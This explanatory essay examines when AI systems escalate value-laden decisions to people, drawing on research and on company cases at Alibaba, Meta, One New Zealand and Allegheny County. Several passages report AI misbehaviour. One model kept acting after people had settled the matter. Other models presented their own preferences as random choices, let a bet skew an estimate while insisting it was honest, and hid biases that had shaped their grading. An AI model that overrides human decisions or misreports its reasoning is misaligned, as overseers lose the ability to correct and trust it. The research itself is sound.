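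Shaikh (2026) works on producing that figure in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*. His method updates an estimate of the model's eventual success while the model is still writing its answer, and hands the task over if the estimate falls too low. In a first test, a small coding model passed tasks to a larger one, and the estimate separated successes from failures more accurately as the answer progressed. However, a programmer can check code by running it, while the utility has no comparable test of whether it should disconnect a bereaved customer.

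DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju avoid this difficulty by counting the recorded human decision as correct. Their fine-tuned model could therefore follow the cost rule perfectly and still repeat a disputed lending practice without escalating any cases.

### Escalation on Moral Machine dilemmas

The Moral Machine data provide test cases that clearly involve a value judgment. In one scenario, a car will kill two elderly pedestrians who are crossing legally if it continues, or three passengers if it swerves. The model predicts which group a survey respondent chose to save, then decides whether to act on that prediction or escalate. Content filters prevented the researchers from testing the two GPT-5 models.

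The table sets the other six models' results beside their implicit thresholds from the four main datasets.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Accuracy on dilemmas, with signal | Escalation, with signal | Escalation, without signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 61.2% | 68.3% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 70.4% | 93.4% | 91.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 70.2% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 65.8% | 84.0% | 94.6% |
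| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | 67.5% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | 65.1% | 96.5% | 93.5% |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju conclude that the models recognise ethical dilemmas as inherently uncertain. The high escalation rates alone are weak evidence for this. Five of the six models had implicit thresholds above their accuracy on the dilemmas, so they would probably have escalated most of these cases even if they had treated them like difficult hotel bookings. Only Qwen3.5-9B clearly departed from its usual behaviour, because its 56% threshold implies that it would normally act on most cases at 61% accuracy.

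The small effect of the signal is better evidence that the risk of a wrong prediction doesn't explain the escalations. Adding the signal changed the escalation rate by no more than 3 points in five of the six models. It raised Mixtral 8x7B's accuracy from 39.5% to 65.1%, yet the model escalated slightly more often. The moral content of the dilemmas is a plausible alternative explanation. However, the comparison is only between having a signal and having none, so it doesn't show whether a signal of 95% would have led the models to act.

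### Why models seldom hesitate over kidneys

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Each model went through the same 14 comparisons as the human participants, 60 times. People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their responses, while the models did so in 0.2% to 6.2% of theirs.

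The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it in most comparisons, but the models rarely did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare overall.

The choice of models cannot fully explain the contrast with the Moral Machine results, because both experiments included Llama 3.3 70B. The model escalated at least 97.7% of the driving dilemmas but seldom expressed indecision about the kidneys.

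The form of the question probably matters more. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's protocol, a model first gives an answer and is then asked separately whether a person should decide, so it can be decisive in the first turn and cautious in the second. The kidney experiment combined the two questions, and none of its extra options passed the case to a person. A coin flip settles the case immediately. "I need more information" is closer to escalation, but it implies that a fact is missing, and a choice can be hard even when all the facts are known. Running the kidney cases through the two-turn protocol would test this explanation directly.

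Whether a case looks like a dilemma may also contribute. A Moral Machine scenario is plainly a dilemma, since someone dies whatever the car does. Allocating a kidney also decides who lives, but the experiment describes the patients as short lists of attributes, so a model may treat the choice as an ordinary ranking task. In a related test by Dickerson and colleagues, both DeepSeek models behaved this way, always choosing the younger patient regardless of health or drinking. This fits the explanation but does not separate the effect of how the cases look from the effect of how the question is asked.

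Three of the same researchers later got a very different result when they tested 12 newer models in 19 configurations, some with extended reasoning (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*). A kidney could go to Patient A, who had no harmful habits, or Patient B, whose drinking, smoking or drug use might have contributed to the kidney failure. Among human participants, 67.6% gave the kidney to Patient A. Most of the model configurations chose to decide at random in nearly every response, and the configurations with extended reasoning gave the kidney to Patient A only 9.4% of the time.

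The preference for a random choice persisted across several wordings, including "flip a coin". Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier experiment to the scenario. The two patients were otherwise identical and the habit had no effect on the medical outcome, so the only reason to prefer Patient A was that Patient B was to blame.

These random choices reflected a preference for equal treatment, not hesitation. On a seven-point scale, the models rated the unfairness of allocating the kidney by past behaviour at 5.6 on average, compared with 3.9 for people. When models had rated Patient B highly responsible and still chose at random, their written reasoning usually acknowledged that responsibility and then set it aside for the sake of equal treatment. They had therefore settled the value question with a rule of equal chances, which the hospital might not share, and a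 hospital that treated the random choices as requests for help would misread them.

An organisation also cannot rely on a language model to choose at random. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to break ties between leisure activities for a user. Several models more often picked the activities they had stated a preference for in a separate conversation, and they mostly presented the result as random. An organisation that wants a random choice should use ordinary software to make it.

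Training can make a model hesitate more often, but it is harder to make it hesitate over the right cases. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, who could choose one of two patients to receive a kidney or flip a coin. The best model's accuracy in predicting these decisions rose from 45.2% to 65.8%. The models never flipped a coin before training and often did afterwards. But over 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's training, a number in the prompt determined when to escalate, but no such number shows which kidney cases people find difficult.

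### Noticing a value question in routine work

The bereaved customer's file would reach the utility's system among hundreds of other overdue accounts, with nothing to mark it as a moral question. The two-turn protocol also includes a question about escalation in every case, whereas a model doing routine work may have to raise it unprompted.

Models are fairly good at finding moral considerations when someone asks for them. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 1,000 short cases and asked them to list the morally relevant features. They repeated the test with irrelevant details, emotional anecdotes or unrelated chat histories added. The lists made with and without these distractions had an average similarity in meaning of 0.80 to 0.86 out of 1, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated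 cases. The distractions often changed the number of features listed but had little effect on their content.

Kilov and colleagues caution that a model could score well by producing the same generic list every time, and that skill in analysing written cases may not carry over to practice. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports cases in which irrelevant context led models to behave immorally. Both points can hold, because a model can identify the same considerations each time and still weigh them differently. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between moral judgment and behaviour widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents.

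In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine models in simulated jobs. In one, an agent that monitors an industrial site detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that will stop the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In another, a support agent must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one because of the cost. In the third, an agent at a financial company has been told to link to the privacy policy, but the customer wants a direct answer.

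The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario, with the same facts in different words, and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of stakes. For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed how often the model took the action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Higher stakes usually had a consistent effect, so the models weren't behaving at random, but whether an agent acts or holds back can depend heavily on how the request is phrased.

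A model can be consistent and still fail to escalate when it should. Several models did what the engineer asked at every level of harm, and they scored close to the maximum because Libert and colleagues treat both options as defensible and reward stable choices. A company that had written the approval rule would count each of those decisions as a missed escalation.

Libert and colleagues also tested whether models change course once the people involved have settled the matter. In the privacy scenario, GPT-5.4 reliably followed their decisions, although its choices had been erratic beforehand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes insisted on giving details to the customer even after the customer had asked to read the policy online and the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors. Ignoring a decision in this way defeats the purpose of escalating. The researchers warn that three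 scripted scenarios are too few to rank the models.

Dividing a task among agents can also hide a value question. In a lending task described in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), a single agent handling the whole task considered ethics explicitly and refused more often. When several agents shared the task, those working on financial projections or market research did not see the ethical concerns that other agents had raised, and carried on. Agents that did recognise a problem often added a caveat or compliance language instead of blocking the proposal. A utility that gives one agent the payment history and another the customer's correspondence could have the same problem, because the agent that calculates the debt would never learn of the death.

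Even a factual estimate can hide a value judgment. Betley and colleagues asked models how many spots all living giraffes have in total, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good or a bad cause depending on the answer. In one run, an estimate above 40 million would have benefited the bad cause. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows its estimates falling from 54 million to 36 million, with repeated assurances that it was being honest. In a more ordinary task, coding agents gave higher marks to texts labelled as the work of more capable models, and mostly did not disclose that the labels had influenced them. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

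Betley and colleagues note that many of the biases were small and some of the tasks were artificial. But if the same thing happened at the utility, a model that favoured leniency towards a customer might report a higher probability that she would repay. The company would receive a seemingly confident forecast, with no sign that a value judgment had affected it. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) raises a similar concern about allocation decisions such as benefits triage, where the standard of fairness a model applies may depend on the prompt's wording and affect outcomes in ways its operators never intended.

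A company can write a rule listing the sensitive subjects it already knows about, as some do for live customer service. To test whether its model escalates sensitive cases without such a rule, the company could mix files like the bereaved customer's with ordinary overdue accounts, let the model escalate any file without asking it about escalation each time, and count how many of the sensitive files it refers to staff. The company should repeat the test with the same facts worded differently, and again whenever it changes the model.

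## Written escalation rules in use at Alibaba, Meta and One New Zealand

A utility that can't rely on its model to detect a bereavement can write a rule that sends every file involving one to a welfare officer. Rules like this make up the escalation policy, which sets out which cases go to whom, with what information, and what happens while they await review. One of the rules can be a confidence threshold, but the others apply regardless of the system's confidence.

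### What an escalation policy specifies

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a compact rule for AI agents. An agent should escalate if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds the agent's spending limit. Any one of these conditions is enough, so a confidence of 0.99 doesn't exempt an irreversible action. A utility would need more conditions than this, and instructions for the staff who receive the cases. Its policy might contain entries like these:

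| Element | Possible entry in the utility's policy |
|---|---|
| Category of decision | Escalate any debt action on an account with a recent death |
| Severity | Escalate any disconnection of a home with a child under two |
| Reversibility | Escalate before forcing entry to fit a meter |
| Novelty | Escalate if no written rule covers the customer's situation |
| Conflict between rules | Escalate if the debt rules and the welfare rules give different answers |
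| Authority | A welfare officer decides the case, and only the head of customer welfare can change the rule |
| What the reviewer sees | The proposed action, the rule that stopped it, the full file and the notes of calls |
| What happens meanwhile | Supply stays on and collection stops; after five working days the case moves to the head of customer welfare |

Category, severity and reversibility are fairly easy to automate, because staff can list the relevant actions and customers in advance. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) calls mandatory controls "hard" rules. If an action breaks one, such as a payment above a set amount, the system blocks it or sends it to a person. A "soft" rule only produces a warning, which the system considers along with the context, sometimes using a language model, before it acts or escalates. Novel situations mostly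 need soft rules, because staff cannot list them in advance, and so do many conflicts between rules. The policy then depends on the model to recognise such cases, and Libert and colleagues found that rewording a case could change what a model did.

*Think Before You Act* also escalates actions that a rule prohibits outright. This is useful only if the person who receives the case can grant an exception; otherwise, the system could just refuse the action.

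The policy also has to specify who decides. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises companies to name the person or role that owns each decision, because otherwise no one is accountable for the verdict when a case is escalated. The official list of roles may be misleading, though. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) gives an invented example of an agent that screens discount requests. The agent follows the documented roles and correctly blocks a new regional director, but it can't tell that the company relies on someone with no formal authority in the system. The utility would have the same problem if its debt managers always asked one long-serving officer about bereavements. An agent that learned this habit would be following someone who isn't accountable for the result, so the utility should either give her the authority to decide or stop treating her advice as a ruling.

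In *Think Before You Act*, the message to the reviewer describes the intended action, the rule that triggered the escalation and the agent's reasoning about whether the action is permissible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* is stricter and counts an explanation as evidence only if it helps the reviewer check something. A welfare officer who reads "the customer has declined support" should therefore be able to open the call in which the customer declined it.

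*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has the agent suspend its work until the higher authority responds. A customer the agent was about to disconnect keeps her power during the wait, but a customer who has run out of prepaid credit has no power while the agent's decision on advancing her more is on hold. The policy therefore needs a default for each kind of action, and a deadline.

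### Why a confident system may lack the right to decide

In *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, Sarker (2026) proposes that company AI systems treat authority as a separate test. The risk of a decision is I × (1 − C), where impact I and confidence C both run from 0 to 1. If the utility's system has a confidence of 0.90, a reminder letter with an impact of 0.1 has a risk of 0.01, while a disconnection with an impact of 0.9 has a risk of 0.09.

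The framework also scores the authority of the sources behind a decision, including whether they are current and apply in the right jurisdiction. In Sarker's worked demonstration, the system may act alone only if confidence is at least 0.75, risk is at most 0.10, impact is at most 0.75, authority is at least 0.70, and the sources fit the jurisdiction and don't conflict. The disconnection's risk is low enough, but its impact is too high. The system might also propose restarting collection eight weeks after the death, with a confidence of 0.90, a risk of 0.05 and an impact of 0.5. Those scores all pass, but the proposal relies on guidance that the company has since withdrawn. This gives it an authority score of 0.4, so the case goes to a person.

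C also includes source authority, along with the model's calibration and the quality of the data. Sarker tests source authority separately as well, so that high values for other factors can't make up for a source that doesn't apply. If no valid source covers a case, or the leading sources conflict materially, the system should report that it has no sufficient basis for an answer. This would catch gaps in the rules and conflicts between them, but it would miss cases where a valid rule gives a result that looks wrong or where staff disagree while citing the same rule.

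Sarker has not tested the framework in the field, only in 200 simulations of 10,000 invented decisions each. These compared the full set of tests with a rule that uses only the model's confidence. Both automated about 44.5% of the decisions, but 8.8% of the automated decisions were wrong with the full tests, compared with 12.3% with confidence alone. High-impact errors fell from 11.9 per 1,000 decisions with confidence alone to 2.5 with the full tests. However, the simulation makes errors more likely when authority is low or sources conflict, which favours a policy that checks for both. It also assumes that the system can observe both perfectly. People still have to set the impact scores and thresholds, and Sarker accepts that the equations do not remove these value judgments.

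In this framework, "authority" means the standing of the documents a system relies on. In an organisation it also means permission to decide, which good documents don't confer. A junior clerk may know the disconnection rules by heart and still need a manager's approval. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a survey of AI systems that produce designs, images and other work, states the principle as "Confidence cannot substitute for authority". It recommends recording permission for each kind of decision and action instead of switching human review on or off for the whole system.

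Learning to defer can leave the system to decide cases on which staff disagree. A test of permission also solves this problem, because the policy can reserve those cases for the head of customer welfare regardless of how well she predicts past rulings.

### Alibaba's three routes to a member of staff

Evidence on how escalation rules perform with real customers is scarce. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace, covering 647 service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. For the first two weeks, staff handled every chat themselves. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly assigned workers supervised an AI agent in some of their chats, while the other 345 carried on as before.

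Under Alibaba's policy, the agent could take only standardised issues, which made up 5.8% of the chats, and staff handled the rest from start to finish. Each of the agent's chats had a designated supervisor and could reach that person in three ways. One algorithm checked for requests beyond the agent's abilities, for instance when a customer's question changed partway through. Another checked for signs of frustration or doubt in the customer's wording. Supervisors could also step in on their own judgment before either algorithm reacted. Whoever took over a chat had to finish it.

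The table compares the agent's chats with similar ones that workers in the control group handled alone. Repeat contact means the customer came back about the same issue within seven days, and ratings run from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues measured duration on a logarithmic scale and read the results directly as percentages, giving 40.8% for the largest increase. The table uses the exact conversion instead.

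| Route to staff | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical limit | 4,879 | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Customer emotion | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Staff stepped in | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No handover | 3,874 | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Handing over a chat because the agent had reached a technical limit took extra time but did not measurably harm the service. When the customer was already upset, the chat took 50% longer and scored worse on both measures of quality. Ratings for chats in which supervisors stepped in were between those of the other two groups, and stepping in may have reduced repeat contact.

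Wang and colleagues put much of this down to timing. The emotional alerts tended to come late in a chat, after frustration had built up, whereas technical alerts and voluntary takeovers came much earlier. Staff also seemed to try less hard after an emotional alert. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 on the other two routes, and a language model rated their transcripts as less proactive, though about equally empathetic. The researchers suggest that workers hold back when they think a conversation is beyond saving, but they didn't measure what the workers thought. Pay could also have reduced effort on all three routes, since the paper mentions a quality bonus only for chats that were not eligible for the agent, but it doesn't explain the difference between them.

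The case for early handover is plausible but unproven, because Alibaba randomised the workers and not the routes. The researchers estimated each route's effect by matching chats on factors including the topic, the customer's history, the worker's record and the tone of the first message. But a chat entered the emotional group because the customer later became upset, while the matched customer may have stayed calm. The comparison therefore can't separate customers whom the agent upset from those who would have become upset with anyone. Supervisors may also have intervened in the chats that looked easiest to save. Ratings are sparse too, with only 446 in the emotional comparison. Alibaba could settle the question by randomly varying how early the algorithm hands over chats.

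The randomised comparison of workers provides stronger evidence. The agent cut duration by about 15% and ratings by 0.41 points across all the chats it was eligible to take. The same workers' other chats became slightly faster, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. Wang and colleagues attribute these improvements to the attention the agent freed up, because the workers switched away from those other chats less often.

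The experiment measured service quality, not whether anyone made the right value judgment. A customer may leave one star after fairly losing a claim, or five after getting an undeserved refund. Alibaba's staff and its agent both followed standard procedures written as decision trees, and the agent could take only the standardised chats, where value-laden edge cases are least likely.

An anger alert would be a poor way for the utility to find such cases, even if it came early, because the bereaved customer may stay polite throughout while someone else loses his temper over a routine meter reading. A rule that escalates any chat with the word "death" in the first message is cruder but would find her sooner. Ratings also fell in chats that neither the algorithms nor the supervisors escalated, by almost as much as in the emotional group. A manager who reviewed only the escalated chats would have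 missed this drop. Repeat contact did not rise, so Wang and colleagues suspect the agent's manner rather than its solutions.

### Who decides that a Meta product is novel

Before Meta releases a new feature for Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, it assesses whether the feature could invade users' privacy or cause other harm. Staff used to carry out almost all of these assessments. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported, based on internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of them. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" that listed the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team itself would then verify that it had met those requirements. People would no longer review projects by default. According to NPR, the product teams would decide which projects still needed human review, such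 as those with new risks or those on which a team wanted more feedback.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". NPR's documents showed that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. These statements can both be true, because many individual decisions about a sensitive subject can be routine. Whether the other decisions reach staff then depends on who separates them from the routine ones.

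Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed the report in an interview with the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He confirmed the questionnaire, but described a system that applies rules people have written in advance, such as rules for deleting data. The system would send people any issue that it flagged or that the rules did not address.

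Much of the dispute is about what counts as a decision. If staff have written a deletion rule and software applies it, the staff have arguably made the decision. But someone or something still has to judge whether the rule covers the new product, and for a value-laden edge case that judgment matters most.

Suppose a team builds a feature that reminds users to message friends they have lost touch with. On the questionnaire, the team truthfully answers that the feature doesn't collect new data, share data with other companies or change who can see a post, and the system approves the project with standard requirements. Nobody has considered that the friend might be dead, or might be a former partner the user fled. The system can't flag a risk that appears in neither the questions nor the answers, and the team has no reason to request a review of a risk it hasn't noticed.

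A team that does notice may have reasons to stay quiet. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly evaluate them on privacy. It does evaluate product teams on how quickly they launch, among other things. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. The campaign group EPIC, in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, adds that assessing a feature takes expertise from several disciplines and an understanding of who will use it and whom it will affect. A technical description of the feature provides little of this.

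The case for automation is still reasonable. Meta says it conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, and experts used to spend hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could start. Written rules also treat similar products more consistently than a changing group of reviewers would. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that people can do only a limited amount in a given time, but she also wanted people to check the automated systems.

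Meta has since cut staff who could do the checking. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* cites an October 2025 Business Insider report that the company was laying off more than 100 people from its privacy and risk teams. According to Futurism's *Risky Business*, the internal memo said technology could now handle many routine decisions, freeing staff for the most complex ones. If Meta later found that it had classed too many projects as routine, it would have fewer experienced reviewers to send them to.

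In March 2026 the company published a fuller account of the new process, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, by Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for products. In most cases AI does a first pass, and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the "most novel and high-impact challenges". Manual processes are to be "the fallback — not the default". The AI also pre-fills key documents and scans product proposals and code for problems.

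Scanning proposals and code could partly correct the questionnaire's weakness, because the system no longer depends only on what a team chooses to report. It might find that the reminder feature reads old message histories, even if the team forgot to mention it. It is less certain that the system would flag the question of the former partner.

The documents that AI fills in raise a different problem. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997 between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. A system that selects the options and describes the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off. At Meta, an expert who receives a completed form describing a feature as a minor change has the formal right to disagree, but she would first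 have to suspect that the description was wrong, which is hard if she is inclined to approve what the system proposes.

Meta told NPR that it audits automated decisions on projects that people don't assess. This is the right kind of safeguard, but Protti's account gives no figures for audits, errors or escalations, so outsiders can't tell how often they happen. The figures are important because, at Meta's scale, even a low error rate could affect many products. If Meta conducted 20,000 reviews a year, automated 90% of them and wrongly classed 1% of those as routine, 180 products would launch each year without the human review they needed. To judge the system, an outsider would need to know how many projects reach people, how many of those the product teams sent themselves, and how often a random audit finds a project that should have gone to a reviewer.

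*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a transparency standard for such questions for companies that develop the most advanced AI. They would disclose which consequential decisions they reserve for people and every case where an AI agent made one of those decisions anyway. It would be useful for Meta to add its criteria for "novel" and the name of whoever can change them.

### One New Zealand and the matrix of ambiguity and risk

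Meta sorts individual projects as they arrive. An organisation can also sort whole types of decision before it deploys a system. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, offers a matrix for this based on ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is high when the data allow several reasonable answers, and risk is high when a mistake would be costly or hard to reverse.

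| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Routine: automate, while a process owner monitors patterns | Consequential: automate within limits, while staff handle exceptions |
| High ambiguity | Exploratory: staff experiment with AI and monitor what it does | Strategic: executives lead, with AI in support |

The researchers illustrate the matrix with One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents in operation in early 2026. They class whether an agent may act for a customer, for example by upgrading a phone plan, as a consequential question. The company decided that clear limits made automation acceptable here, since having a person answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it. One absolute limit is that the company must never get a price wrong for a customer, and it uses this limit to decide which customer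 interactions need a person. It also introduces agents to small groups of customers first and gives each agent a named business owner who is accountable for its results.

The price rule works well because every plan has a correct price that staff can check. It doesn't help staff decide whether to charge a price that is correct. If a widower wants to end his late wife's contract early, an agent can quote the exact cancellation fee, but the company still has to decide whether to waive it. MIT CISR's definition of ambiguity doesn't distinguish this kind of question from a lack of facts.

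MIT CISR drew the matrix from 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, and its account of One New Zealand relies partly on material the company approved. MIT CISR therefore describes how managers intend to divide decisions. It reports that agents resolve more than 60% of questions in One New Zealand's app, but does not report how many cases go to staff or how often staff reach a different answer.

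The matrix also classifies decisions by type, but value-laden edge cases occur within types that look unambiguous. A plan upgrade is simple for most customers but less so for the confused elderly customer in Libert and colleagues' test. Both upgrades belong in the same cell, so a company using the matrix still needs a rule for individual cases, such as stopping the sale and calling a named member of staff when a customer doesn't seem to understand what they are buying.

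## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County: staff who overrule the score

Sending a case to a named member of staff achieves little if she approves whatever the system proposes. Some of the best field evidence on how reviewers behave comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff see a computed risk score for each family and often overrule it.

### What the score predicts and what staff see

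Pennsylvania requires the county to investigate every report that alleges child abuse as state law defines it. Most reports allege neglect instead, and the county can choose to investigate or dismiss these (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). A call screener gathers information about the family and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Since August 2016 the screener has also run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that draws on county records such as earlier reports, court cases and time in jail.

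*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version of the county's screening tool, which combined two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county dismissed the report. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. The software ranked each estimate and converted it to a score from 1 to 20, so a 20 meant the estimate was in the top 5%. Staff saw only the highest score that either model gave any child in the report. Later versions estimate only the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years.

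A foster-care score of 18 or more made an investigation "mandatory", although a supervisor could still dismiss the report after documenting the reasons. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the later form of this rule. If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screener sees the words "High Risk Protocol" and no number. The county then investigates unless a supervisor approves a dismissal. A similar notice recommends dismissing reports with low scores and no young children, but staff can investigate them without approval, so it is easier to overrule a low score than a high one.

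### How much risk justifies an investigation

Suppose the model correctly gives a child a 15% chance of removal within two years. The county still has to decide whether that is enough to send an investigator to the family's home. A visit may bring the family help, but according to the tool's documentation, an investigation can also harm families. A manager who considers an unnecessary visit a minor inconvenience might investigate at 5%, while one who considers it a serious intrusion might wait until 30%.

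Chow's rule could determine the cutoff if we knew how many unnecessary investigations are as bad as one missed case of severe neglect. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that the harms and benefits of an investigation are unknown, so the county uses a cutoff of 18 without that comparison.

The number of investigators also affects which families are investigated. Staff investigated about 45% of discretionary reports both before and after the tool arrived, probably because that is as many as the agency has resources for. If the county hired more investigators, staff could visit lower-risk families without anyone reconsidering how much intrusion is acceptable.

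### The fault that displayed wrong scores

Until late 2017, a software fault made the tool display some incorrect scores. Database queries wrongly returned zero for parts of a family's record, so a parent with a long history could appear to have none. Most scores were correct or close, but some were far off.

Creating such errors deliberately in real reports of neglect would have been unethical, so De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the accidental ones. They recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with the decisions on 11,802 reports. If staff had simply followed the display, reports with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whatever the correct score was.

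Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. When the correct score called for a mandatory investigation, staff were about as likely to investigate whether the displayed score was right or far too low. Investigators, who did not see the scores, later opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the 11-to-15 range whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

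Staff were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They overruled the mandatory label more often when the display had applied it by mistake, but they still investigated 57% of those reports, compared with 66% of all reports marked as mandatory. Below the highest scores, overestimation had little clear effect on their decisions.

Screeners could have produced much the same pattern without noticing any errors, if they decided from the family's file and gave the score little weight. Staff did not ignore the tool altogether, though. Among reports whose correct score fell in the mandatory-investigation range, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards.

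The study also can't show whether staff chose well when the facts were complete and the question was how much risk to tolerate. It treats the score the model would have produced from complete records as correct, so it shows only that staff compensated for missing facts.

### Racial disparity with and without staff discretion

Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions of staff who used the tool with a hypothetical policy of investigating every report that scored 15 or more. They first found that the policy would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated, while staff decisions produced a 9-point gap. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the comparison with corrected data from the county. The table shows the revised figures for discretionary reports.

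| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Staff discretion kept the gap below what full automation would have produced. But the gap was almost the same before the tool existed, so staff mostly avoided adopting a larger inequality rather than reducing the one already present in the county's decisions. The difference between the tool alone and staff also depends on the cutoff. In the original data, the tool alone had a larger gap than staff at every cutoff the researchers tried from 10 upwards, but a cutoff of 15 gave the second-largest gap.

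The new data reversed the comparison of accuracy. The researchers counted an investigation as accurate if the child was later removed or someone soon made another report, and a dismissal as accurate if neither happened. The tool alone scored 51.0% against 46.5% for staff in the first analysis, but 48.4% against 50.4% in the second. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any clear claim about which was more accurate. They also doubt that the test is fair, because an investigation can itself lead to a removal and staff are not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

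### Why staff disagreed

In July 2021 the researchers observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. Staff said they treated the score as one piece of information among many. Several complained that it did not reflect the allegation itself. One screener said that even a report that a father had killed the mother in front of the children would not affect the score.

Others described scores that were too high. A family might score high again because an anonymous caller had repeated an allegation that the county had just investigated and found baseless. In another case, a judge had asked the county to look into the family of a child who was already in custody. The family scored 20. It had many earlier reports and had used public mental-health services more than fifty times. The screener wanted to dismiss the report because investigating the home would achieve nothing while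 the child was locked up.

Nine of the thirteen thought the tool overrated families with long public records and underrated those with few. One screener said wealthier people go to private therapists, whose records the county doesn't hold. Five screeners also tried to allow for racial bias among the people who make reports. One imagined a caller shocked to hear a Black parent swear at a child. The screener thought the swearing was "tacky" but harmless. In a post with the same title as the paper, GroupLens (2022), a research lab at the University of Minnesota, adds that most staff regarded the smaller racial gap as a side effect of judging each case in context.

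These accounts are plausible, but they don't establish what caused the figures in the table. The interviews took place about three years after the decisions, when staff were using a later version of the tool. The researchers also showed staff the disparity statistics before asking for their thoughts, which may have encouraged staff to find an explanation.

### Information, experience and authority

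De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff could make up for wrong scores. Staff could open the original records, which still showed the information missing from the score. They had learned to judge reports before the tool existed, an advantage that later recruits would lack. They also had the authority to disagree with the score. Writing a recommendation before running the tool, as screeners did in the process that Cheng and colleagues describe, probably helped too.

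These are good conditions for an organisation to copy, but the county never varied them one at a time, so nobody knows which of them mattered. Access to the records may have helped a lot, because it meant staff did not have to rely on a prepared summary, whereas Meta's reviewers may have to. But reading the records takes time, and Rittenhouse and colleagues note that screeners may not be able to review all the data in detail.

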